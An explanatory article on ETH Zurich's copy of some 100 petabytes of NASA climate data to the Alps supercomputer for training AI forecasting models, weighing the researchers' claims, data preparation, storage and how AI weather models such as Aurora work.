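# Swiss researchers train AI on NASA climate data for disaster forecasting

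## What did the Swiss researchers do, and what do they expect from it?

In July 2026 ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university, announced that its researchers had copied about 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of climate and Earth observation data from NASA, the US space agency, to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The data were already public, and NASA still holds the originals. ETH wants to use the copy to train artificial intelligence (AI) models on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS, to forecast weather, climate and natural hazards. Worry about cuts to US science was a secondary motive. In September the news agency AFP reported from Lugano that a revolution in disaster forecasting was under way, and outlets from South Africa to Turkey ran the story.

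### The copy, and the report that came later

ETH's engineers copied the files from NASA's cloud servers, according to *ETH Zürich sichert Klima- und Umweltdaten aus den USA*, a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF dated 16 July 2026. AFP reported the story on 20 July, under headlines such as Digital Journal's *Swiss researchers hoard vast trove of NASA climate data* (2026). Nobody else lost access to the data, so "hoard" is a slightly odd word. In Pakistan Today's *Swiss researchers copy Nasa data for AI training* (2026), the ETH climate physicist Reto Knutti said of the data, "It's not a secret."

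The copy contains roughly six billion files, averaging about 17 megabytes each. Knutti compared its total size to that of 20 million feature films, which works out to 5 gigabytes per film, about right for high definition.

Accounts differ on how long the copying took. SRF reported that ETH's engineers worked on the transfer for several months. *ETH Zurich centralises climate and Earth observation data*, a notice from the Swiss climate science forum ProClim, also dates the copying to "the past few months" and appears to reproduce the start of ETH's own announcement. But Knutti told AFP that it took about a year, a figure that appears in Lecourrier.vn's *Des chercheurs suisses mettent à l'abri un gigantesque trésor de données climatiques* (2026) and in most of the later coverage. Possibly, though this is a guess, the year covers the whole process, including preparation and tests, and the months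 cover only the period when engineers were moving most of the data. Copying 100 petabytes continuously would require about 3 gigabytes per second over a year, or between 9 and 10 over four months. Either rate is plausible for a supercomputing centre, so the calculation doesn't show which account is right.

AFP published its second report on 11 September 2026, when the data had already been in Lugano for at least eight weeks. The accompanying photographs show Knutti and the head of CSCS next to Alps on 27 August, according to the caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *Researchers eye AI revolution in natural disaster forecasts*. The report's new element was a glacier collapse on the border between Nepal and China on 26 August, which caused a flood that left thousands of people dead or missing. AFP presented the Swiss work as something that might one day help to flag such events in advance.

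Knutti's quoted words are "a revolution in weather forecasting" in eNCA's *Researchers eye AI revolution in natural disaster forecasts* (2026), the fullest English version of the September text. He also talks about weather forecasting in the French version, Lecourrier.vn's *Des chercheurs entrevoient une "révolution" des prévisions grâce à l'IA* (2026). AFP widened this in its opening sentence to a revolution in forecasting natural disasters and attributed the wider claim to the researchers. Knutti may have said something similar that wasn't printed. The difference still matters because a good weather forecast, though a large part of a storm warning, is only a small part of a warning that a mountainside is about to collapse.

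### Who is behind it

Thomas Zurbuchen started the project. He is an astrophysicist who headed NASA's science programme from October 2016 to the end of 2022 and moved to ETH in 2023. He told SRF that the aim is to train AI models, and that more data should make forecasts of weather, climate and natural hazards more accurate. In Switzerland, he hopes to predict glacier collapses and landslides, and to track changes in the vegetation of forests and fields.

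Zurbuchen is also the appointed director of a new Earth observation centre, ETH Swiss GeoLab, which has much the same purpose. ETH Zurich Foundation's *Jörg G. Bucherer-Foundation enables foundation of Earth observation centre* (2025) describes the plan. The Bucherer foundation is giving 10 million Swiss francs a year for ten years, and the canton of Lucerne, where the centre will be based, is adding 2.8 million over the same period. ETH expects the centre to reach full size by 2030, with about 100 staff. Its core will be a technical platform that links data from satellites, drones, weather stations and other sources, and its possible topics range from early detection of landslides to forecasts of crop yields. ETH announced the plan on 8 July 2025, at about the same time as the copying began, if Knutti's figure of a year is right.

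Knutti directs the Center for Climate Systems Modeling, or C2SM, which manages climate data and models for ETH and partners such as MeteoSwiss, the national weather service. He made most of the claims that reached the news, and his hopes rest mainly on speed and low cost. He also keeps mentioning the work still to do. In July he told AFP that making sense of the archive would be a colossal job, and that it would be something of a waste to collect so much data that no one could interpret.

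Thomas Schulthess, a professor of computational physics who runs CSCS, told AFP that researchers work differently when they can move data in seconds instead of waiting days for it. He expects that having the NASA files close to Alps will make large climate and weather models much simpler to develop. He also hopes for research that "we would not even have thought of before".

### Two ways to compute the weather

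Most of what follows depends on the difference between a physics-based model and an AI weather model.

A physics-based model computes the weather step by step from equations of motion, heat and moisture. The program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. At each step, it uses the equations to calculate the state of every box a short time later from the current state of that box and its neighbours. Smaller boxes capture more detail, but they require more boxes and shorter time steps, so the amount of computation rises steeply. Russo (2025) described simulations on a time scale of ten seconds with ICON, a physics-based weather and climate model shared by Swiss and German institutions. At that pace, one simulated day takes 8,640 steps. MeteoSwiss needs a machine like Alps for its forecasts because they require so much computation.

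Engineers can speed these models up, but only modestly. An ETH team recently rewrote the part of ICON that solves the equations of atmospheric motion. That part now runs up to 30 percent faster, and whole climate simulations run 10 to 15 percent faster (Bandikova, 2026). Gains of that size are a milestone in this field, which helps explain why a method that might be hundreds of times faster causes such excitement.

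An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of solving the equations. The network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and it has learned from past data how the weather changes from one moment to the next. During this learning stage, called training, software gives the network the state of the atmosphere at some past moment, and the network computes the state for, say, six hours later. The software compares the result with the actual weather, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over decades of weather data. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but it happens only once. Afterwards the values stay fixed, and the network produces a forecast from today's weather.

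Nobody measures temperature and wind at every point in the atmosphere, so weather services estimate them using a procedure called data assimilation. The service starts with a short forecast it made a few hours earlier and compares it with the observations that have since come in from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. It then corrects the forecast towards the observations, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. This produces a complete estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which is the starting point for the next forecast.

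Scientists can run the same procedure over old observations, using one modern system for the whole period. This produces a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather without gaps. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Developers of AI weather models widely use it as training data because it has a value for every place at every hour, which a network needs to learn how the weather at one hour leads to the weather at a later one.

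So the usual AI weather model relies on physics-based models for both training and forecasting. It learns from a reanalysis, which a physics-based model helped to fill in, and it normally starts each forecast from an estimate produced by data assimilation, for which a physics-based model usually supplied the first guess.

Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks, whereas a task-specific model does one job, such as forecasting rain. AFP's July report used "foundation models" more loosely, for data-driven forecasting models in general. The narrower meaning matters for the Lugano project because an archive that covers greenhouse gases, clouds, rainfall and ice sheets is an obvious choice for a model with many uses, but far more than a plain weather model requires.

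### What the researchers claim

The news reports run several claims together. They need pulling apart, since good evidence for one may do very little for the next.

Knutti told AFP that an AI model can forecast several days of weather for the whole globe in about a minute, while the traditional method takes hours. He also said in July that such models can be a thousand times faster than physics-based ones. These figures don't quite match, because if the traditional method takes five hours, a one-minute forecast is 300 times faster. For the larger figure, he may have been comparing the amount of computation rather than the time taken, or a different pair of models. The minute presumably also excludes the observations and data assimilation that come before the forecast.

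Sources differ on how Knutti compares AI models with traditional, physics-based ones. In AFP's July text, as published by Lecourrier.vn, he says that the data-driven models already outperform the traditional ones. In the ProClim notice, he expects only that AI models "could complement" them. Both statements might be true of different models or different measures of skill, but a weather service that believed the stronger one might question whether to keep paying for physics-based models.

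Knutti said that because a trained model takes little computing power to run, forecasters could run it more often, perhaps every few minutes, to check for a particular weather pattern, and that this makes it possible to build early warning systems that save lives. But more frequent runs don't improve warnings by themselves, because an ordinary AI model will produce the same forecast again if nothing has changed since the last run. Extra runs are useful when new observations have arrived, or when forecasters run an ensemble, which means starting the model from many slightly different states and looking at how far the results spread. To support Knutti's claim, the extra runs would have to detect dangerous weather earlier than existing forecasts do, or estimate its probability more accurately.

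The promise that AI will find patterns nobody has seen is the vaguest one, and the wording is mostly AFP's. Zurbuchen did say something close to it in 2025, when he expected GeoLab's platform to detect things that had not been visible before. But in the examples in AFP's September report, the warning signs were visible in satellite images to people who looked. Those examples are Nepal and Blatten, a Swiss village that a glacier collapse destroyed in May 2025. Far more images exist than people can look at, so a machine that examined them all would be useful even if it discovered nothing new. A real test of the stronger claim would be whether a model can pick out a sign that specialists have not described and that then precedes events not in its training data.

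The hope of earlier warnings covers floods, landslides and glacier collapses, which develop in different ways. A flood after heavy rain depends on the weather, so a better weather forecast should help. A glacier or rock face can give way after months of slow movement, and repeated measurements of the ground are then more useful than weather data. Knutti told AFP that the Blatten collapse was "visible in satellite data more than a year before". That is encouraging, but it is a judgement made after the event. To assess the value of such data as a warning, one would also need to know how many other slopes moved in a similar way without collapsing. Close monitoring allowed the authorities to evacuate Blatten a week ahead, so the case mostly shows that monitoring a mountain works. AI might help decide which of thousands of mountains to monitor.

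Knutti's hope that the model could help regions without supercomputers got less attention in the press. A large machine such as Alps would do the computationally intensive training once, and a weather service with ordinary computers would then run the finished model. This is plausible, but the service would still need an estimate of the current weather to start from, and would have to get it from somebody who does data assimilation. It would also need some assurance that the model performs well over its own territory, where there may be few weather stations to check it against.

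None of these claims depends directly on the NASA archive. When Knutti spoke of forecasts in a minute, he was describing AI models that already existed, which learned mostly from ERA5 or similar data. The link to the archive is Zurbuchen's claim that more data will make the forecasts more exact. That's a reasonable expectation, because more data has helped in many other areas of AI, and satellites measure things that a weather reanalysis covers poorly or not at all. But most of the 100 petabytes could add little to a five-day weather forecast and a lot to, say, the mapping of unstable slopes. Researchers could find out by training the same model with and without the new data and comparing the results on events that neither version has seen.

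### What exists so far

The copy exists. ETH has the NASA files in Lugano, with another 40 petabytes to follow from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

AFP reported in September that the researchers were using the data to develop AI models. The eNCA text doesn't name a model or give a size, test result or release date. By early December 2026, no model trained on the Lugano archive appears to have been released. That isn't suspicious after five months, but it means nobody can yet credit any forecast to the copied data. Early warnings are still a hope, and they would require more than a finished model, since people would have to receive them and act on them.

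The data have to be prepared before any of this can happen. On 11 March 2026, four months before the announcement, C2SM advertised for a data manager in ETH Zurich's *Earth Systems Data Manager (Petabyte-Scale Infrastructure)* (2026). According to the advertisement, C2SM and CSCS were building a "petabyte-scale data lake", a large shared store for very different kinds of observations and model output. The advertisement does not mention NASA, but the NASA files very probably belong in this store, given its size, location and timing. Much of the work still had to be done. The new manager was to find out which observations researchers need, check the collections for quality and completeness, document them for other users, and begin work on a platform that would show users what data there are. The post was for two years at first, with a possible extension.

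## What is in the NASA archive, and why keep it beside a supercomputer?

NASA's Earth science archive holds measurements from dozens of satellites, along with data from aircraft, ground stations and computer models. In 2021 it held about 40 petabytes, and NASA expected it to hold more than 245 petabytes by 2025, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory article *NASA turns to the cloud for help with next generation earth missions*. That forecast assumed that SWOT and NISAR, two satellites that produce enormous amounts of data, would both be in orbit by about 2023. SWOT launched in December 2022, but NISAR did not launch until July 2025, so the archive was probably well short of 245 petabytes when ETH began copying.

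This makes it hard to say what share of the archive ETH copied. If the archive had reached 245 petabytes, the copy would be about 41 percent of it, but nearly all of it if the archive had only just passed 100. The actual share is probably somewhere in between.

The data go back 50 years, SRF reported, but most of the volume must be recent. NASA held 40 petabytes in 2021, so even if ETH took all of it, the other 60 of the 100 petabytes would have entered the archive in the past five years, either as new measurements or as reprocessed versions of old ones. The long record, which climate researchers value most, is therefore the smaller part of the data.

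Radar satellites increasingly dominate the archive's volume. NASA JPL estimated about 20 terabytes (20,000 gigabytes) a day for SWOT, which measures the height of seas, lakes and rivers, and about 80 terabytes a day for NISAR, which maps land and ice. At that rate, NISAR would match the whole 2021 archive in less than a year and a half. NASA's *ESDIS Pathfinder Initiative Successfully Delivers Large-Scale Data in the Cloud* later gave a higher estimate for NISAR of up to 140 petabytes in three years, compared with 88 at the earlier rate. The two estimates probably cover different sets of data products.

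Some of the archive comes from Europe. NASA keeps a copy of the radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, and NASA's *Large Scale Data Transfer Study* describes software for moving 6 petabytes from the European Space Agency (ESA) to NASA for Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2, a collection that combines American and European images of the land. If ETH copied these collections too, some of the European data has now returned to Europe.

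### Five of the sources

| Source | What it measures | How often | How finely | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | Sunlight and heat from land, sea and cloud | Nearly the whole Earth every one to two days | 250 metres to 1 kilometre | Since 2000 |
| GPM, with its IMERG maps | Rain and snowfall | Every 30 minutes | About 10 kilometres | Since 1998, using older satellites |
| GRACE and GRACE-FO | Changes in the mass of water and ice | Monthly | About 300 kilometres | Since 2002, with a gap in 2017–18 |
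| ICESat-2 | Height of ice, land and trees | The same track every 91 days | A laser pulse every 0.7 metres, but kilometres between tracks | Since 2018 |
| NISAR | Movement of the ground and ice | Every 12 days | About 10 metres | Since 2025 |

MODIS is a camera-like instrument that NASA flew on two satellites, Terra and Aqua. It records 36 bands of visible and infrared light, which NASA uses to map features such as snow cover, fires, haze and leaf density. Clouds block its view of the ground, which makes it harder to use for studying floods.

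GPM is a joint mission of NASA and the Japanese space agency. Its main satellite carries a radar and an instrument that picks up microwaves from raindrops and ice. One satellite passes over any given place too rarely to follow a storm, so NASA's IMERG software combines readings from many satellites, using the main one as the reference. Where its half-hourly maps still have gaps, IMERG fills them with estimates, made partly by moving the last observed rain along with the weather.

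GRACE measured gravity with two satellites flying about 220 kilometres apart, and GRACE-FO continues the work. As the pair approaches a region with extra mass, the leading satellite is pulled first and moves slightly ahead. The satellites measure the distance between them to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Scientists can use a month of these measurements to calculate where mass has increased or decreased, and most of the mass that moves from month to month is water. The method works well for large areas such as the Greenland ice sheet or the groundwater of northern India, but its resolution is so coarse that Switzerland, about 350 kilometres from end to end, covers little more than one data point.

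ICESat-2 fires a laser at the ground 10,000 times a second and times how long individual particles of light take to return. The travel time gives the height of the surface. The satellite measures nothing between its tracks, so a small Alpine glacier may get very few readings.

NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with the Indian space agency, can observe the ground through cloud and at night. Software compares the echoes from two passes over the same slope, 12 days apart. If the slope has moved towards or away from the satellite, the wave comes back at a different point in its cycle. NISAR's main radar has a wavelength of 24 centimetres, and the wave travels down and back, so a movement of 12 centimetres shifts the echo by one complete cycle. The software can detect a small fraction of a cycle, so it can pick up movements of about a centimetre, although snow or new vegetation can spoil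 the comparison.

Neither SRF nor AFP named the missions whose data ETH has, so none of these five is confirmed. SRF listed greenhouse gases, clouds, precipitation and ice sheets among the contents. GPM would fit the precipitation, and GRACE and ICESat-2 would fit the ice sheets, but other NASA missions measure the same things. It would be very strange for a general climate archive to omit MODIS or GPM. NISAR is doubtful because it began delivering data only after ETH's engineers had started copying, so the copy can hold at most a short record from it. Unfortunately, NISAR may be the most useful of the five for predicting glacier collapses and landslides, as Zurbuchen hopes to do.

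### From a signal to a map

NASA sorts its data into processing levels from 0 to 4. Suppose a cloud of Saharan dust is drifting over the Atlantic and MODIS passes overhead.

A detector in the instrument picks up sunlight reflected by the dust and converts it into a number between 0 and 4,095. The satellite sends this number to the ground along with millions of others. NASA's software puts them in order and removes duplicates and transmission errors to produce Level 0 data. For Level 1, the software adds the time and position of each reading and uses the instrument's calibration to convert the numbers into physical brightness.

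Level 2 is the first stage at which the data give a quantity useful to weather scientists, in this case the amount of dust. The software compares the brightness in several bands with the brightness that different amounts of dust would produce, and picks the best match. This gives one estimate for each patch of about 10 kilometres, still laid out along the satellite's path. For Level 3, the software averages these estimates onto a regular grid, here one degree of latitude and longitude (about 110 kilometres at the equator). This produces one map per day, which anyone can plot without knowing the satellite's path.

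Level 4 combines measurements with a model. It includes NASA's reanalysis, MERRA-2, the American counterpart of ERA5, which covers the atmosphere from 1980 onwards on a grid of about 50 kilometres. NASA's scientists estimate haze from MODIS brightness readings from an earlier stage, then use the estimates to correct a short model forecast of where the dust should be. They use these readings instead of the Level 3 dust map because data assimilation works better with separate readings, each with its own time and place. They do the same with temperature, wind and humidity readings from many other instruments. The finished product has a value for dust everywhere, including under clouds where MODIS could not measure it.

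MERRA-2 has about a fifth as many grid points as ERA5, which is one reason developers of AI weather models usually prefer ERA5. But MERRA-2 tracks dust, smoke and sea salt as they move through the air, and ERA5 doesn't. A model meant to warn of wildfire smoke might therefore learn more from MERRA-2.

Each higher processing level makes the data easier to use but removes some detail. A crack opening above a village may show in a Level 1 radar image, but it will not show on a map with cells of 50 or 100 kilometres. A training set for landslides would therefore have to come from the lower levels, which are the largest and take the most work to use.

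### How much of it can train a model?

The archive holds fewer than 100 petabytes of distinct data, and possibly far fewer, partly because of repetition. If it contains the Saharan dust at Levels 1, 2 and 3, and again inside MERRA-2, those are four versions of one event. NASA also reprocesses old measurements when its methods improve, and the archive may hold both versions. Repetition wastes space and can also spoil a test, because a model trained on one version of a flood and tested on another has in effect been trained on the answer.

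The records also have gaps. Clouds hide the ground from MODIS, and nothing replaced GRACE for about eleven months between the end of the first pair of satellites and the launch of the second. Instruments also change. NASA's *Data Collections* lists rainfall from TRMM, GPM's predecessor, every three hours on a quarter-degree grid, and only between 50 degrees north and 50 degrees south. IMERG covers the globe every half hour on a finer grid, and a model could treat the extra detail as a change in rainfall. Terra and Aqua, the satellites that carry MODIS, have drifted from their original orbits and now pass over at a different time of day, so shadows in the images have changed length even where the terrain has not changed.

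The grids don't match either. In NASA's list, a map of leaf area has cells 1 kilometre wide, while a map of the sunlight and heat leaving the Earth has cells one degree wide. At the equator, about 12,000 of the small cells fit into one large cell. The right way to combine them depends on what the model is for.

Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni (2026), in *A harmonised dataset for Earth system foundation models*, show how much work harmonising data takes. They brought hundreds of variables, including MODIS vegetation and GRACE water mass, onto ERA5's quarter-degree grid with one value per year. They had to reconcile different ways of numbering longitude, repair the seam where the map's left and right edges meet, and leave out years with missing months. They also had to drop one carbon dioxide dataset because its licence forbids derived works. They warn that putting so many variables on one grid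 can still produce false correlations. Their dataset would suit a model of slow changes in land use or climate, but it couldn't support flood warnings, because an annual value can't show a three-day flood. Every harmonised dataset leaves something out, so ETH will probably need several.

The shortage of labelled disasters is harder to fix. NASA and IBM trained the Prithvi models on parts of NASA's archive. The first, released in August 2023, learned from about 1 terabyte of Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 images of the United States by filling in parts that the software had hidden, which requires no labels. But to fine-tune it to map floods, its developers needed images in which a person had marked the water. They used Sen1Floods11, a public collection with 446 hand-labelled images from 11 flood events. Landslide collections have more images but also draw on few regions, and glacier collapses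 that satellites recorded in detail beforehand are rarer still. Another 99 petabytes of unlabelled images would help a model learn what valleys normally look like, which might reduce the number of examples it needs, but the supply of examples would still be limited by how many collapses have happened.

Later Prithvi models used more data, but still very little compared with the Lugano copy. Prithvi-EO-2.0, released in December 2024, was trained on 4.2 million short series of images from around the world. Each series has four dates and six bands, so the full set is roughly 10 terabytes or a little more, about a ten-thousandth of the Lugano copy. Prithvi WxC, a weather and climate model released in September 2024, was trained on 160 variables from 40 years of MERRA-2, perhaps 15 terabytes. In 2025, IBM and ESA built TerraMind, which combines radar, ordinary images, elevation and other kinds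 of data. All of these models are open, and other groups have adapted them to tasks such as mapping burned land and crops. This kind of mapping is not forecasting, though a map of a flood that has already happened is useful to rescuers.

Prithvi's developers chose to train it on a small fraction of NASA's archive, though they could have used much more. Computing time may have been the limit, or additional images of the same field may soon have stopped improving the model. Both probably played a part. A machine like Alps would ease a limit on computing time. If repetition was the problem, a larger archive helps mainly by offering more places, instruments and rare events to choose from.

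### Alps, and where the copy sits

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia Grace-Hopper processors, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics chip of the kind used for AI. These and the other figures are in CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*. On a standard test, Alps sustains about 435 petaflops, or 435 million billion calculations per second. Schulthess told SRF that it was probably the most powerful computer in the world, but at least three American machines have exceeded 1,000 petaflops on the same test. Alps is still very large for a climate project. Its graphics chips have 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 1 petabyte in total, so together they could hold one percent of the NASA copy at a time.

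The climate researchers share Alps with other users. CSCS divides the machine into what it calls versatile clusters, each tailored to one group of users, and Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026) describes the system as flexible research infrastructure more than a fast calculator. MeteoSwiss has a cluster for its forecasts, with a backup in Lausanne. ETH's climate modellers simulate the whole Earth system, from ocean to carbon cycle, at a resolution of 2.5 kilometres, as Bandikova reported in November. Swiss AI developers also use Alps. In July 2026, a week after its notice about the NASA data, CSCS announced a new version of Apertus, an open language model from ETH, its sister university EPFL and CSCS itself. Anyone training a large model on NASA data would have to compete with these users for computing time.

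Schulthess's main argument for the copy was speed, which can be checked with arithmetic. The table shows how long it takes to move three amounts of data once at the speed of a good office connection, a fast research link, and Alps's main disk system. Network speeds are in bits and disk speeds in bytes. With both in the same unit (a byte is eight bits), the disk system is 80 times faster than the research link.

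| Amount of data | 1 gigabit per second | 100 gigabits per second | 1 terabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes (roughly Prithvi-EO-2.0's training set) | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 5 petabytes (roughly ERA5) | 15 months | 4.6 days | 83 minutes |
| 100 petabytes (the NASA copy) | 25 years | 93 days | 28 hours |

So his contrast between seconds and days is fair for somebody with an ordinary connection, but with a fast research link it holds only for very large amounts of data. If NASA's servers could keep up, a team that wanted to train another Prithvi could download the data over such a link in minutes and would have little need of a local copy.

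The 28 hours in the last column apply only if the NASA files are on the main disk system and nobody else is using it. That system has 8,480 disks and a usable capacity of 101 petabytes. The NASA copy would nearly fill it, leaving almost no room for MeteoSwiss, Apertus and other users, and CSCS describes it as scratch space, which is for temporary files. The copy is almost certainly stored elsewhere. Hürriyet Daily News carried AFP's description of "servers connected to the supercomputer", which could mean new disks that CSCS bought for the purpose or a mixture of disks and tape.

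CSCS also has two tape libraries of 130 petabytes each for archives and backup. Tape is cheap and lasts well, but a robot has to fetch each cartridge and the drive has to wind the tape to the right place. If CSCS had 50 drives reading at 400 megabytes a second (an assumption, as the number isn't public), reading the whole NASA archive once would take 58 days. On-site tape would then be only somewhat better than a network link to another country. Adding the NOAA data would make space tighter, because 140 petabytes are more than one library can hold.

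CSCS most likely uses tiered storage. The manufacturer's software already moves files between Alps's different kinds of storage, so CSCS could keep popular collections on disk and the rest on tape. Researchers would then get the popular ones in seconds but might wait hours or days for an obscure one.

The files are also small, which makes the archive harder to copy and read. A single file averages 17 megabytes, which Alps can handle easily, but there are six billion of them. To copy them all in a year, ETH's engineers had to move about 190 files every second. A program that took a hundredth of a second to find and open each file, one at a time, would need almost two years just to open them all. Engineers avoid this by opening thousands of files at once or by repacking them into larger ones.

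### The data platform

C2SM and CSCS now have to repack the data, among other tasks. C2SM has done similar work on a smaller scale. Its *Climate Model Data* lists its collection of results from the world's climate models, the largest part of which was 520 terabytes in 5.5 million files in 2021. The NASA copy is about 190 times as large as that part and has about 1,100 times as many files. C2SM keeps the model results both as downloaded and in a smaller version that its staff have checked, standardised and put on a common grid. Keeping two versions would also make sense for NASA's data, but work that a few people could manage for 520 terabytes will need a great deal of automation at this scale.

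CSCS has been hiring for a job that closely fits this description. ETH Zürich's *Senior Storage & Data Engineer* advertises a two-year post in Lugano on a weather and climate project, and its pitch begins with "Storing petabytes is the easy part." The engineer is to build catalogues, arrange files to suit how training programs read them, and record where each dataset came from and how it has been changed. Applicants should understand why simple storage layouts fail with "billions of small files". The advertisement doesn't name NASA, but few other weather projects in Lugano can have that many files.

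A warning system would depend on the records of the data's origin. If NASA discovered that a satellite's calibration had been wrong for two years, ETH would need those records to find out which models were trained on the faulty data and retrain them.

In March, C2SM began looking for its own data manager to set common standards for describing and accessing the data, according to ETH Zurich.

### Why not compute in the cloud?

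NASA began moving its archive to commercial cloud servers, mainly Amazon's, so that researchers wouldn't have to download it. Downloads were becoming impractical with satellites like NISAR on the way. Researchers can now rent computers in the same data centre as the files, run their programs there and download only the results. ETH has nevertheless downloaded data from the archive to its own site.

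The cloud is cheaper for small jobs, because NASA pays for the storage and a user who needs 50 processors for an afternoon pays only for that time. Training a large model there is much more expensive. A thousand AI processors running for 30 days use 720,000 processor-hours, which at an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour comes to about 2.2 million dollars for one attempt, and developers usually need many. Switzerland has already bought Alps, so an extra month of training there adds to the electricity bill and makes other users wait. But ETH has to pay for the storage, and a disk system like the one Alps already has would need thousands of disks, plus staff to replace the broken ones. The copy is worth the expense only if people use it heavily for years.

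The speed advantage is smaller than it looks, because a rented computer next to NASA's files can read them quickly too. Access is slower when the files are in America and the computer is in Lugano. In *AlpsB*, CSCS engineers Upton, Tissieres and Martinasso (2025) compare several ways for Swiss researchers to get ERA5, which raises the same issues on a smaller scale. A version in Google's cloud is easy to reach but lacks some years and variables. The official European data store has everything, but users wait in a queue. The fastest option was a store with a direct line to Alps. The engineers were presenting their own system, so a favorable result is to be expected, but their reasoning is sound.

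Control is probably the best argument for keeping a copy. ETH can rearrange the files to suit its models and keep a fixed version so that others can repeat an experiment, and no cloud company can change the price halfway through. But a copy goes out of date. ETH could still train models on it, but any warning system would also need a live feed of current data from NASA or another agency.

A similar German project, terrabyte, has been running for several years. It is a computing platform for satellite data, run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. It opened with about 50 petabytes of online storage, according to DLR's *Platform for High Performance Data Analytics (HPDA) in Earth observation* (2023), and is connected to DLR's satellite archive of around 60 petabytes. DLR keeps the data current by continuously uploading from ESA and NASA rather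 than relying on a single large transfer, as its *A plattform for high-performance data analysis* explains. In 2026 terrabyte's operators were adding storage and computing power for AI, and Scientific Computing World's *LRZ expands terrabyte platform to meet growing demand for Earth observation AI* presents the platform as an alternative to the largest cloud companies. The Swiss idea therefore isn't new, though ETH has taken in far more NASA data at once than anyone is known to have done before.

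### The link to Bologna

CSCS had already tried the opposite approach with European data. ECMWF keeps one of the world's largest weather archives in Bologna, Italy. CSCS installed a storage system inside ECMWF's data centre and connected it to Alps instead of copying the archive. ECMWF calls the system the DataHypercube, and engineers in Lugano call it AlpsB.

A researcher using the Alps supercomputer might want the hourly temperature over the Alps for every August since 1990. The request goes to Bologna, where software called Polytope extracts those values from the much larger global files. Only those values are sent to Lugano. The system has about 600 terabytes of fast storage for the latest forecasts and 2 petabytes for older data. ERA5 takes up more than 5 petabytes and doesn't fit, so CSCS planned to keep a selection there, based on what Swiss researchers ask for, and let users query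 the main archive for the rest.

The extracts travel over two separate 100-gigabit lines by way of Milan and Geneva. Upton and colleagues reported in May 2025 that each line reached about 92 gigabits per second in tests. At that speed, one line would take about five days to transfer all of ERA5. ECMWF's forecasts alone total about 320 terabytes a day, and fetching them all would continuously use nearly a third of one line's capacity. The engineers faced some unusual obstacles, including an existing cable that crosses the Swiss-Italian border through a river and the need for permission from the Italian foreign ministry to send network equipment from Switzerland to Italy.

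This link may matter more for AI weather models than the NASA copy does. In an initial survey, CSCS asked C2SM's researchers which data they wanted from Bologna, and they mostly named ERA5. The survey covered only ECMWF's products, so the researchers may also have had a use for NASA's. Still, a team in Lugano trying to build a better five-day forecast would probably start with the data from Bologna.

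Researchers need a CSCS account to use the Bologna system, which CSCS designed mainly for the Swiss weather and climate community. Access to the NASA copy will probably work similarly, although ETH doesn't appear to have published the rules. C2SM's platform is meant for the scientific community, and CSCS accepts applications for time on Alps from companies and from researchers abroad. A flood forecaster in Nepal could therefore apply, at least in principle. Anyone who needs only a few files can get them more easily from NASA's website.

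## How does an AI model forecast the world's weather in about a minute?

An AI weather model is fast because it predicts the weather six hours ahead in a single calculation, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 calculations. A physics-based model needs thousands of short steps to cover the same ten days.

Although there are newer models, Aurora is a good one to follow through a single forecast because the Swiss model ESFM extends it. Microsoft released Aurora in 2024, and Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues described it in a 2025 *Nature* paper, *A foundation model for the Earth system*. Aurora has 1.3 billion adjustable values. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of atmospheric data, mostly output from weather and climate models, then fine-tuned it for air quality, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. Bodnar and colleagues report that it beat the operational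 forecasts in all four.

### One forecast, step by step

The forecast starts from an estimate of the present weather on a grid. A quarter-degree grid has 1,440 points around each circle of latitude and 721 from pole to pole, or 1,038,240 in total. At each point, Aurora takes in temperature, humidity, two components of the wind and the height of the air layer at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus four quantities at the surface. That makes 69 values per point, or about 72 million numbers. Aurora needs two such sets, one for now and one for six hours ago, because a single snapshot doesn't show which way a storm is moving.

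Next, a part of the network called the encoder compresses these maps. It cuts each map into about 65,000 patches of four by four points and converts each patch into a list of numbers that summarises it. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) explain in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* that the encoder also condenses the levels of the atmosphere into a smaller, fixed number. It then adds the location, area and time of each patch. These steps let Aurora accept data with different levels and grid sizes, an ability that a foundation model needs.

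The main part of the network then works out the change over six hours. It groups neighbouring patches into windows and calculates how much each patch should influence every other patch in its window. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their edges. Partway through, the network merges patches into a coarser map, and later it restores the finer one. The coarser map lets distant regions affect each other, which matters because a jet stream blowing at 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 kilometres in six hours.

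Finally, a decoder turns the patches back into 69 maps, which show the weather six hours from now. The software then discards the older of the two input states, adds the new forecast as the current state and runs the same network again. Four rounds produce a forecast for tomorrow, and 40 produce one for ten days ahead.

Each step also carries forward errors from the one before. A network trained only on single steps from accurate data may do badly when it starts from its own slightly wrong output, so developers usually finish the training with sequences of several steps.

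None of these steps contains an equation of motion, so it's unclear whether the network has learned anything about how the atmosphere works. Kasteleyn and Lucic traced which inputs most affected Aurora's internal picture of Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. The important inputs lay around the storm's centre and fronts, and surface winds were linked to features at or slightly above the height where airliners fly. When they hid the most important 1 percent of points, the output changed 3.3 times as much as when they hid a random 1 percent. This suggests that Aurora uses the storm's structure, not just what is typical for the place. But they studied only one storm, using a small version of Aurora that had very likely trained on data from 1987.

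### Where the speed comes from

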